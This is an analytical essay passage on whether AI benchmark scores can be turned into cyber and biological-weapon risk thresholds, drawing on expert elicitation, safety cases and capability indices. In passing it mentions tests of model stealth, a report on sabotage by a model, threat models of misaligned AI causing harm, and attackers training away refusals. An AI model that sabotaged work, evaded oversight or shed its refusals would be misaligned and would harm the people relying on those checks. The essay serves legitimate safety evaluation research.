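The estimates rose again for a hypothetical model that could solve everything in both benchmarks. Neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. In the two ransomware scenarios, the estimated number of attackers grew for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. If these estimates are roughly right, the same pair of benchmark scores corresponds to quite different changes in risk depending on the attacker and the target, which is a reason to prefer separate mappings to a single one.

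The two decreases are probably misleading. The simulated experts did argue that current AI tools might slow down or mislead highly skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if nobody expects less harm. For quantities such as damage per attack, the method calculates the mean as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the ends of the range. If the baseline runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, its mean is 23.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5–15, the mean falls to 10.

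Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, which both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated one. Because the factors are multiplied, these gaps compound; if two factors are each 70 per cent lower, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of what it would have been, an elevenfold difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

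### One score, two answers

A smaller study from March 2025 shows how far experts can disagree about a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about a criminal group attacking a large company in the S&P 500 share index. The group has already tricked its way in and now has to create malware that works. Professional forecasters had put its chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. The experts estimated the group's chance if it had help from a model whose hardest solvable task was one of five from Cybench. Each task's difficulty was measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

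Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven people's answers for the two easiest tasks and five people's for the rest. The experts worked in two groups, and their final estimates were as follows:

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
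| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. But of the experts' five answers for the hardest task, two are below that second range and three are above it, so the range averages two opposing views.

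Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, which involves many connected problems. They also thought that few people know how to use a model well. Discussion probably sharpened the split by pulling people towards the rest of their group. One expert in Group B lowered their answer for the easiest task from 75 per cent to 30 per cent after hearing the others.

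The experts also asked what defences the company had, how good the criminals were at using AI, and how much time they had. The scenario specified an attacker, a target and a method, but it wasn't specific enough to give the question a single answer. More detail might settle the disagreement about the criminals' skill, but not the one about whether puzzles are good evidence of practical ability, because that concerns the benchmark.

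### Making the attacker's skill a variable

Company thresholds are often vague about the attacker too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), compares the cyber thresholds in companies' safety policies. It criticizes thresholds that refer to automated attacks on well-defended targets without saying whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A developer might then underestimate the risk by testing the model without considering what an expert could do with it. Amazon's policy is clearer than most because it specifies a "moderately skilled actor". OpenAI's "High" threshold requires the targets to be "reasonably hardened" but doesn't describe the attacker.

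Jackson and colleagues also criticise undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and cut-offs that classify a model as either risky or safe when risk is a matter of probability. They argue that no single benchmark can determine whether a model poses an intolerable risk.

They propose that developers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a set of possible states, and the arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. When new evidence changes one variable, a computer recalculates the probabilities for the rest. Analysts can also start from a bad outcome and work back to its likely causes, or change one input at a time to see which affects the result most.

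SaferAI uses Bayesian networks as well, but each of its networks has a fixed attacker and target. A broader network could include the attacker's skill as a variable. If *P*(*a*) is the share of attempts by attackers of type *a*, the risk at score *s* is

*R*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)

where the sum covers every type of attacker. This is the general form of the average calculated earlier for the invented harm. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the user is a novice or an expert, but it does have to estimate how common each is and revise the estimate as this changes.

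Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how a developer might build such a network. They divide the effect of AI into how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can target them, how far attackers can automate the work, and how many attacks result. Published research can supply some of the probabilities. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54 per cent of fully automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Jackson and colleagues present the phishing example as an illustration of the method, not as a finished threshold. They warn that data are scarce, that the network's structure and numbers both need regular review, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

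### Gaps between and inside the scenarios

A set of local mappings can replace a general one only if it covers most of the risk. Nine scenarios out of a possible 560 might do so if they include the most common and most damaging attacks, and SaferAI chose them with this in mind. However, the team often had to narrow a scenario further before they could estimate its risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that decision-makers would ideally have a single figure for total risk and that the method can't yet provide one.

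New kinds of attack are a particular problem because the method starts from a baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. The experts would have to estimate the number of attackers directly, with no history to draw on. This matters because many safety thresholds are supposed to detect models that let people attempt things they couldn't before.

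Some harms also span more than one scenario. In the stolen-login scenario, the thief's work ends when the logins go on sale, but much of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses them. The SaferAI team modelled the thief in detail and the buyer only roughly. It considered just one use for the logins, ransomware, although buyers might have many others. The team suggests linking scenarios into chains, which would help, but the scenarios would then no longer be separate.

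The scenarios themselves also have gaps. Dividing an attack into small steps makes each step easier to match with a benchmark, but SaferAI accepts that modelling specific pathways "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". Experts can allow for unusual routes when they estimate whether a state will get into a network, because they can draw on knowledge of many past intrusions, but not when they estimate whether one particular technique will work. Different experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. Formulas for alternative routes normally include a term for unlisted routes, which SaferAI sets to zero for simplicity.

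Larger steps would avoid some of these problems and include pathways that small steps leave out, but they fit the benchmarks less well. A larger step can be completed in more ways, so any one benchmark is less informative about all those ways, and experts have to guess how a score relates to each one. SaferAI splits a step only if an expert can estimate the parts better than the whole. This is a sensible compromise, but the many-pathways objection still applies within each large step.

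### Missing benchmarks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether common benchmarks measure the right things. They took 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, common sense and social bias. An AI model then sorted the questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The researchers also judged which capabilities and tendencies matter for each of the four major risks in the code:

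| Risk | Share of questions that are relevant |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

Even these figures overstate how many questions test dangerous capabilities. The count for manipulation is so high mainly because it includes questions about social bias and ordinary factual questions, where a wrong answer counts as a false statement. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Of the 1,595 questions relevant to cyber offence, 1,353 concern a general tendency to encourage illegal activity, and just 31 test offensive cyber skills. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

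However, the six benchmarks don't include specialist tests such as Cybench, and developers have other tests for some of the missing capabilities. Google DeepMind, for instance, has tested models for stealth. The study therefore shows that a developer can't build these mappings from general benchmarks, but suitable tests may still exist.

SaferAI's search is better evidence of a shortage, because it covered specialist tests in a field with many of them. The team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving attackers what they need. It therefore also used Cybench and BountyBench to estimate social engineering risks, assuming that skill at technical tasks gives some indication of other abilities. Amateur phishing is a form of social engineering, so the scenario with the largest estimated increase is one the benchmarks hardly test. The simulated experts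 justified the increase by citing models' ability to write personal emails and gather information about victims, neither of which is a Cybench task. A model that was good at both but poor at technical puzzles would get a low score and a low estimated risk, even with the right threat model.

### Whether expert estimates amount to a law

Kim's local bridge laws are still laws, so they have to hold for unobserved cases. SaferAI's estimates at least have the right form, since experts say what would happen if an AI model could solve a given task, whether or not such a model exists. Unlike Fodor's immortal scientist, who had plenty of observations but no basis for prediction, SaferAI has predictions but, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data connecting benchmark scores to the factors in its risk model.

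The predictions therefore depend on the experts' judgement, which was uneven. One expert in the nine-person panel gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of capability, which implies that the benchmark makes no difference. Another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts were less certain when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when they were far from the average. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which makes little sense because they had been told that the model could also do all the easier tasks.

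Poor estimates don't prove that there is no law to find, just as the inaccuracy of early thermometers didn't prove that temperature follows no laws. Successful predictions could be better evidence of a law. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before the results of experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. It also expects a substantial rise in real-world double-extortion ransomware attacks per attacker once models can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for security companies to see. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them.

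But the result might be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminal tactics are changing at the same time and the method doesn't yet model how defenders will respond. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p has largely stopped locking files and now relies on stealing them. If other ransomware groups do the same, double extortion could become rarer even if AI makes these groups more dangerous.

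The comparison with temperature is weakest here, because the relation between a benchmark score and ransomware damage changes with ransom prices, policing and security software, while the relation between temperature and molecular motion in a gas stays the same. Murray and colleagues call their mappings "static", but they also write that risk models will need constant updating as cybercrime changes. A mapping for a threat model therefore needs a date, as an exchange rate does.

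### Block's objection to narrower domains

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block raised a general objection to dividing a subject into ever smaller domains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that if psychologists narrow their kinds until each matches a single neural kind, psychology will lose most of the generalisations that make it useful. Ronald Endicott later supported this with evidence that the brain can perform one function with different structures after an injury, during development or when a task changes. Terence Horgan suggested that one person's brain might even be able to realize a mental state in several ways at one moment, in which case a single person is still too broad a domain for a local reduction.

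The same regress can arise with threat models. A ransomware gang might write its own software for one attack and buy it for the next, or lose its best programmer and start to depend on AI for work it used to do without help. Even a threat model for this one gang would cover several pathways. The questions at the Cybench workshop were also requests for narrower domains. If the company's defences, the criminals' skill with AI and the time available each had three levels, a single scenario would become 27.

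Mapping each threat model separately soon becomes impractical. SaferAI reports that one scenario can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. At that rate, one panel would need more than 46 years to assess all 560 combinations, and most of its estimates would be out of date long before it finished. The team is therefore interested in simulated experts, which are much faster, but the tenfold disagreement over ransomware suggests that they are not yet a reliable substitute.

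However, a regulator doesn't need the kind of generality that Block wanted for psychology. Block was concerned about explanation, such as what all creatures in pain have in common. A regulator wants to know how much harm to expect, and it can add up the damage from ransomware, espionage and sabotage even if no law covers all three. If the scenarios don't overlap, the total at score *s* is

*R*(*s*) = Σ *R*(*s*, *T*)

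where the sum covers every threat model. This restores a single figure for each score, but only for as long as the list of threat models is complete and the mapping for each one stays the same.

### Answer or concession

A defender of this reply can say, with Lewis, that a threshold always concerned particular attackers and targets, even if nobody wrote them down. Once the developer specifies them, the same score can indicate high risk in one scenario and low risk in another without contradiction. Physicists don't have a single account of temperature either, but thermometers are still useful.

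A critic can answer that the defenders have conceded the objection, which is that no fixed mapping exists from capability score to outcome. They offer only a conditional mapping, which also depends on the attacker, the target, the method and the date.

The critic is right about fixed mappings, but how much a company has to concede depends on what its policy claims. Amazon's threshold already specifies a moderately skilled attacker, so the reply mostly adds detail to an existing condition. Google claims that a model below all its critical levels is an acceptable risk, without specifying an attacker. Restricting that claim to particular attackers and targets would make it a different and weaker one.

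The reply is also much more useful for rule-in inference than for rule-out inference. If a sound mapping shows that a model would cause unacceptable damage through ransomware alone, the total risk is unacceptable too. But a low estimate for ransomware doesn't show that the total is low. Similarly, Kim could have a complete theory of human pain without knowing anything about octopuses. A developer that wants to justify releasing a model by its low scores therefore needs a mapping for every threat model that could add significantly to the risk.

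## Second reply: find the step that every pathway needs

The second reply would spare developers most of the work of mapping every threat model separately. Pathways to a harm can differ in many ways and still all require the same step. According to this argument, a model that can't help anyone with that step can't add much to the risk, however good it is at everything else, so the developer only has to test for that step.

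The earlier proof about necessary conditions supports this when nothing but the model could supply the step. Usually something else could, such as a hired specialist, and then the model's weakness limits the risk without removing it. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt gets past the shared step without the model's help, and *q* the chance that it then gets through everything else. The risk per attempt is

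*p* × *q* ≤ *p*

A model that is useless for the shared step can raise *q* but not *p*. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 0.1, so one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Perfect help with all the other steps would raise *q* to 1 and the risk to 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the original risk, but the model can't raise it any further.

This ceiling is useful only if it is low. If half of attackers can manage the shared step without help, the model's weakness there offers little protection. The ceiling also applies to each attempt, so the total risk can still grow if the model makes the other steps so easy that more people try.

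### The expensive stages of a cyber attack

Google DeepMind has looked for the hard steps in cyber attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker researches the target, prepares a weapon such as malware, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, controls that software remotely, and does the intended damage, such as stealing data.

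The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with other incident records, and chose seven common types of attack to study. It thinks the main danger is that AI will make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. It proposes to track this the way economists track inflation, by measuring the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

To find the expensive stages, the team chose 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. Ten security experts at Google estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team then converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. The estimates are rough because only one or two experts assessed each attack, though a second expert reviewed the estimates when only one had made them.

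Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of an attack's total resources. They don't explain the counts in their results, but these appear to be the number of attacks in which each stage met that standard:

| Stage | Attacks where it took at least a tenth | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the weapon | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
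| Doing the intended damage | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the weapon | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing software | 2 | 3.2% |

If that reading is right, no stage was expensive in all 13 attacks.

The team then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, allowing it 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The team judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Both the model and the 30-command limit are now well out of date, given how much AISI's results improved with larger budgets.

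The results also varied by skill. The model succeeded 40 per cent of the time at avoiding detection, 30 per cent at developing malware, 11 per cent at gathering information and 6 per cent at exploiting weaknesses. The overall score of 22 per cent does not show that the model's best skill is useful mainly during installation and remote control, the two stages that least often required a lot of resources.

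### Costly steps and necessary steps

A stage that takes a tenth of the resources may not be a bottleneck in the stricter sense of a condition that every minimal pathway includes. Someone going on holiday abroad may spend the most on the flight, but they might be able to take a train instead, while they can't go without a passport, which costs much less.

The experts in Google's survey estimated the cost of the route that each group of attackers had taken, but did not say whether another route would have worked. Preparing the weapon was the most expensive stage on average, but an attacker may be able to avoid most of that work by obtaining a ready-made tool. A cheap step can still keep most people out. If an attack needs a week's work from a rare specialist, the fee might be 2 per cent of the budget, yet most groups may be unable to find one.

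Another drawback of a percentage rule is that a step can become a "bottleneck" without getting any harder. Suppose four steps cost $60,000, $30,000, $8,000 and $2,000. The third accounts for 8 per cent of the total, so it doesn't qualify. If AI cuts the cost of the first step to $5,000, the total falls to $45,000 and the third step qualifies because it now accounts for 18 per cent.

The cost figures do support a more modest rule-out inference. A model that helps with only one stage can't save an attacker more than that stage costs. Going by the averages, free help with installation would save about 3 per cent of the resources, and free help with preparing the weapon about 36 per cent. This helps defenders decide where to spend money, which is the framework's main purpose. It doesn't show that an attack is impossible without help at a particular stage.

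### From a failed test to low risk

Developers make the stronger claim in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. Several papers in 2024 explained how to write one for a model that is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for the risk of cyber attacks and makes explicit each step of the argument from threat model to proxy tasks to test results.

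*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a standard list of premises. The claim to be supported is that a system could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if anyone could download it and use it without restrictions. In outline, the premises are:

1. A red team, whose members think like attackers, has identified strategies for causing such an outcome.
2. A system that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies.
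3. The system can't do the proxy tasks, even after further training on them.
4. Such training reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it has to anticipate.

If every strategy requires the same step, premise 2 is much easier to satisfy, because one set of tasks can represent that step for all of them. Otherwise the developer needs suitable tasks for each strategy. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) recommends breaking a harm down into the capabilities it requires and designing tasks that measure one or more of them. Google's cyber challenges can be matched to steps in this way. Some require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a single machine or service,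 others to avoid detection, and others to achieve a larger goal across a simulated network.

Failing a proxy task is evidence that a model can't perform the step it represents only if the task is no harder than the step. If someone can't drive round an empty car park, we can conclude that they can't drive in traffic, but we can't conclude that from their failure to win a race. Ruling out an outcome this way therefore requires fairly easy tasks, whereas SaferAI's mappings needed benchmarks that current models had not yet mastered. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 11 of 12 hard challenges, but that is little evidence about attacks that need only the skills tested in the easy ones, half of which it solved.

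The argument also needs all six premises to be true. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 74 per cent sure that all of them are true (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). If any premise is false, the model may still be safe, but the developer hasn't shown that it is.

### How inability arguments have fared since 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models being unable to cause serious harm, and that developers would need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. This has already happened for some threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating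 AI research, but said this was getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

The same problem arose in computer security. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. The article also quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

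None of these decisions required proof that a model was dangerous. When a model passes a proxy task, the inability argument fails, but the model may still be unable to carry out the harm. The developer then has to find a better test or argue that its safeguards are strong enough.

Newer guidance includes inability as one argument among several, but it can blur the difference between lacking a dangerous ability and being trained not to use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category of "intrinsic" arguments, in which something about the model itself limits the risk. Its example includes both a model that can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and one trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may still have the ability, and an attacker might be able to remove the refusals by further training. Premise 3 in *Safety Cases*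 is meant to exclude this possibility.

### A threshold defined by a role

Anthropic still makes an inability argument for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and it concerns a single role. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

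In its footnotes, Anthropic describes substitution in terms of a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it to do the whole job, from design to deployment, but would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. There are something like hundreds of these specialists, and the comparison is roughly with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

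The 2023 baseline prevents a loophole. If Anthropic compared each model only with the best one already available, a series of small improvements could make the specialist unnecessary without any single model reaching the threshold.

Defining the threshold by a role also avoids a version of the multiple realizability objection. A model might fill the specialist's role by recalling obscure knowledge, reasoning from general principles, running specialised design software, or spotting which of the team's plans would fail. Each method counts if it fills the role. Putnam's functional account similarly defines pain by its role.

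The difficulty is then in designing the test rather than setting the threshold. A quiz on specialist knowledge covers only the first of these ways to fill the role, so a model could fail the quiz and still replace the specialist in another way. To show that a model can't fill the role, a developer has to test every likely way of filling it, or test the result directly and let people use the model however they like. The tests should also let people use any other models and software a real team would have.

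*CB Threat Models* summarises what Anthropic found when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Experts probed the model, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise attempted tasks with and without its help, and automated tests covered particular skills. In one trial, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model. The model tended to favour overcomplicated approaches and couldn't reliably distinguish workable ones from unworkable ones.

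This trial covers the role better than a quiz does, because graders judged the plan and not the particular ability that helped produce it. Failure is also informative, since a team that can't produce a credible plan is unlikely to carry one out. But the team described in the threshold has far more money than a trial participant, and probably more time, so it might succeed with the same model after months of trying.

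### Help that falls short of substitution

A model can make a specialist much more productive without being able to replace one. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 already allows for this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it reasonable to focus mainly on the scenario where expertise is no longer a barrier, but worries that the revised threshold covers only that scenario.

The ceiling from the start of this section is a partial defence. If only teams with a specialist can succeed, and there are only a few hundred specialists, the number of possible attackers stays small. However, the model can still raise *q* for teams that have one. A team of experts that gets a great deal of help but still needs its specialist meets neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, because the other one, for known weapons, concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. In practice, safeguards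 that Anthropic has already added because of that lower threshold may still stop some of these users.

Anthropic dealt with partial help differently in its threshold for automated research. A model can reach this threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Automation with a large effect can meet this second condition even while people remain essential, and the novel weapons threshold has no equivalent condition.

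There is some evidence that people with scientific expertise seek this kind of help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic (2026) says that, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in its September threat report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Weaker models were evidently useful enough for these scientists to try. This doesn't show that any of them made progress towards a weapon, or that they were among the few world-leading specialists Anthropic has in mind.

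### Substitutes and moving barriers

Some researchers doubt that the barrier in biology is as high as developers think. Safety assessments often assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that such assessments may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive.

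The example is good evidence that such work is possible without formal training, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with viruses. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill holds many people back. Both findings are compatible with a barrier that stops most people but lets a few through, and a rule-out claim depends on how many get through.

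A bottleneck can also disappear quickly. A developer that treated the user's technical skill as a bottleneck in 2025 would have been wrong about RAND's simulated attacks within months, once agents could carry them out.

Anthropic's threshold allows for change because it refers to the expertise that is "currently" the main barrier. This keeps the policy accurate, but Anthropic has to check regularly whether expertise is still the main barrier. Other technology might reduce the need for a specialist even if Claude doesn't improve. Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses. If specialised tools take over more of the design work, a general model will need to do less to replace the specialist on a team. A test based on the specialist's old job would then require more than the model needs to do.

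### Pathways nobody listed

Premise 1 of the inability argument requires a list of strategies, and a step shared by every listed strategy may be missing from one that nobody thought of. Arguments about misaligned AI face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient" and examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. thezvi replies that ruling out those eight doesn't rule out everything else. In his view, success against the list would be good evidence only if the eight were like a held-out test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to see how a model handles new cases. Anthropic had prepared for these eight, so its success against them is weak evidence about any others.

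Outside reviewers can provide something closer to a held-out test by listing pathways themselves before they read the developer's list. Google DeepMind's external reviewers found the pathway that may not need stealth by making their own list.

A better defence is to show that the harm itself requires a certain step. Anyone who causes harm with a new biological agent must have obtained it somehow, so this step is part of every pathway, including unlisted ones. But "obtaining the agent" is so broad that there may be many ways to do it, with or without a model. A narrower step, such as "designing it with advice from a world-leading specialist", is easier to test for, but someone might obtain the agent without it. A more general step is more certain to be part of every pathway, but a developer has to test more abilities before concluding that a model can't help with it.

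### Evidence that a bottleneck is real

Researchers could test a supposed bottleneck by varying it separately from the rest of the task. For instance, they could randomly assign teams to do a harmless version of the work with or without a specialist, and with a weaker or a stronger model. If specialist expertise is a bottleneck and neither model can supply it, teams without a specialist should almost always fail, whichever model they use. If the stronger model helps them succeed, it has either supplied the specialist's expertise or made that expertise unnecessary. Comparing the teams with a specialist would show how much the stronger model helps people who already have the expertise.

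Records of failed real-world attacks would also be useful. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks that had done, or could have done, enormous damage, so their cases show what successful attackers spent but not where others gave up. If groups with different skills and methods mostly failed at the same step, that would be good evidence that the step is a barrier. A single successful attack that bypassed the step would show that it wasn't strictly necessary, although it might still stop most attackers.

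Developers could also pay people to try to get around the supposed bottleneck. A red team that has to succeed without a specialist, but can use any other tools and models, is more likely to find substitutes for one than a team that only checks whether a model can answer a specialist's questions. The red team would need to repeat the exercise as new tools appear.

Even if all *n* independent attempts fail, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 10 per cent, and lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300. No laboratory trial so far has been that large, and 1 per cent could still be far too high for a harm on the scale of a pandemic. For harms this severe, a developer also needs an explanation of why the step can't be avoided.

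## Third reply: measure general capability instead

A developer could also measure a model's overall capability instead of looking for the one ability that matters. Different pathways may require different abilities, but if those abilities rise together from one model to the next, a broad measure could track the risk even though no narrow benchmark does. In the invented harm from earlier, a model can supply planning, specialist knowledge or code. If no model is ever good at one of these without being good at all three, a low overall score would show that the model is weak at everything it might contribute to any pathway.

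### Coarse and fine descriptions

Bechtel and Mundale make a similar reply to Putnam. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), they argue that much of the appeal of multiple realizability comes from describing minds coarsely and brains in fine detail. Philosophers say that a human and an octopus are both hungry, since both look for food, but that their brains are in different states, since the anatomy differs.

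In the 1997 version of their paper, Bechtel and Mundale explain how the mismatch can disappear. If mental states and brain activity are both described coarsely, the two animals share a mental state and a kind of brain activity. A fine description of both takes into account that the animals look for different foods in different ways, so their hunger differs along with their brains. The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison.

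They add that neuroscientists already work as if species have much in common. In the early 20th century, Korbinian Brodmann drew on 55 species to map the brain and gave matching areas the same number in each. Researchers still study macaques to learn about human vision, which would be unlikely to help if the two species realized the same visual functions in unrelated ways.

The main criticism is that nobody has explained how to compare the grain of a psychological description with the grain of a neural one. Two maps have the same grain if they have the same scale, but descriptions of minds and brains have no common scale. If we can tell that the grains match only because the two descriptions line up one to one, following Bechtel and Mundale's advice guarantees the one-to-one match it is supposed to reveal. *What is “the grain problem”?*, an online discussion involving Ken Aizawa, raises this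 worry.

Other critics dispute the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro objects that Bechtel and Mundale compare only brain structures that species share through common descent, when the relevant cases would be different brains with similar abilities. Carrie Figdor points to imaging studies in which one task activates different areas in different people, or in the same person on different occasions. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, uses early vision to argue that different mechanisms do converge on the same function, and that this can be seen without choosing an artificially coarse description.

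The objection to capability thresholds may likewise describe the harm coarsely and the capability finely. Mapping each threat model separately describes the harm more finely, while measuring general capability describes the model more coarsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the second strategy to the discovery that electricity, magnetism and light belong to a single type.

The criticism of Bechtel and Mundale also applies here. If a developer defined general capability as whatever makes models dangerous, the measure would match the danger by definition and predict nothing. A useful measure has to be defined independently of danger, for example by benchmark results, so that whether it predicts harm remains an open question.

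A measure of general capability might still average away the differences that matter. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and physicists can ignore the differences between them because pressure depends on the molecules' average energy, not on how it is divided among them. But how dangerous a model is may well depend on which abilities it has.

### How researchers build a composite index

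*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the resulting index uses a statistical model like those used for some school examinations. An AI model counts as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable AI models score badly on it.

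A common formula of this type is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. One unit more capability raises the expected score to 73 per cent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 per cent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores together. It can therefore compare two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark, as long as other results link them.

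The single value of *C* hides a model's particular strengths. Suppose a hacking benchmark and a biology benchmark are equally difficult and have the same *a*. A model that scores 73 per cent on hacking and 27 per cent on biology gets the same *C* as one that scores 50 per cent on both, but the difference matters to anyone worried about cyber attacks.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

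Some evidence suggests that such an index captures more than the benchmarks inside it. METR separately estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, much as AISI does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's measure sped up by 40 per cent that October. However, almost any two measures of AI capability will rise together over several years, so agreement between trends is only weak evidence that two models of the same age will rank in the same order on different skills. Gemini 3 Pro's conflicting results on Google's two sets of cyber tests show how much two measures of the same threat can differ.

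### What a high correlation leaves open

Statisticians often split each ability into a shared part and a part of its own:

ability = λ*g* + *u*

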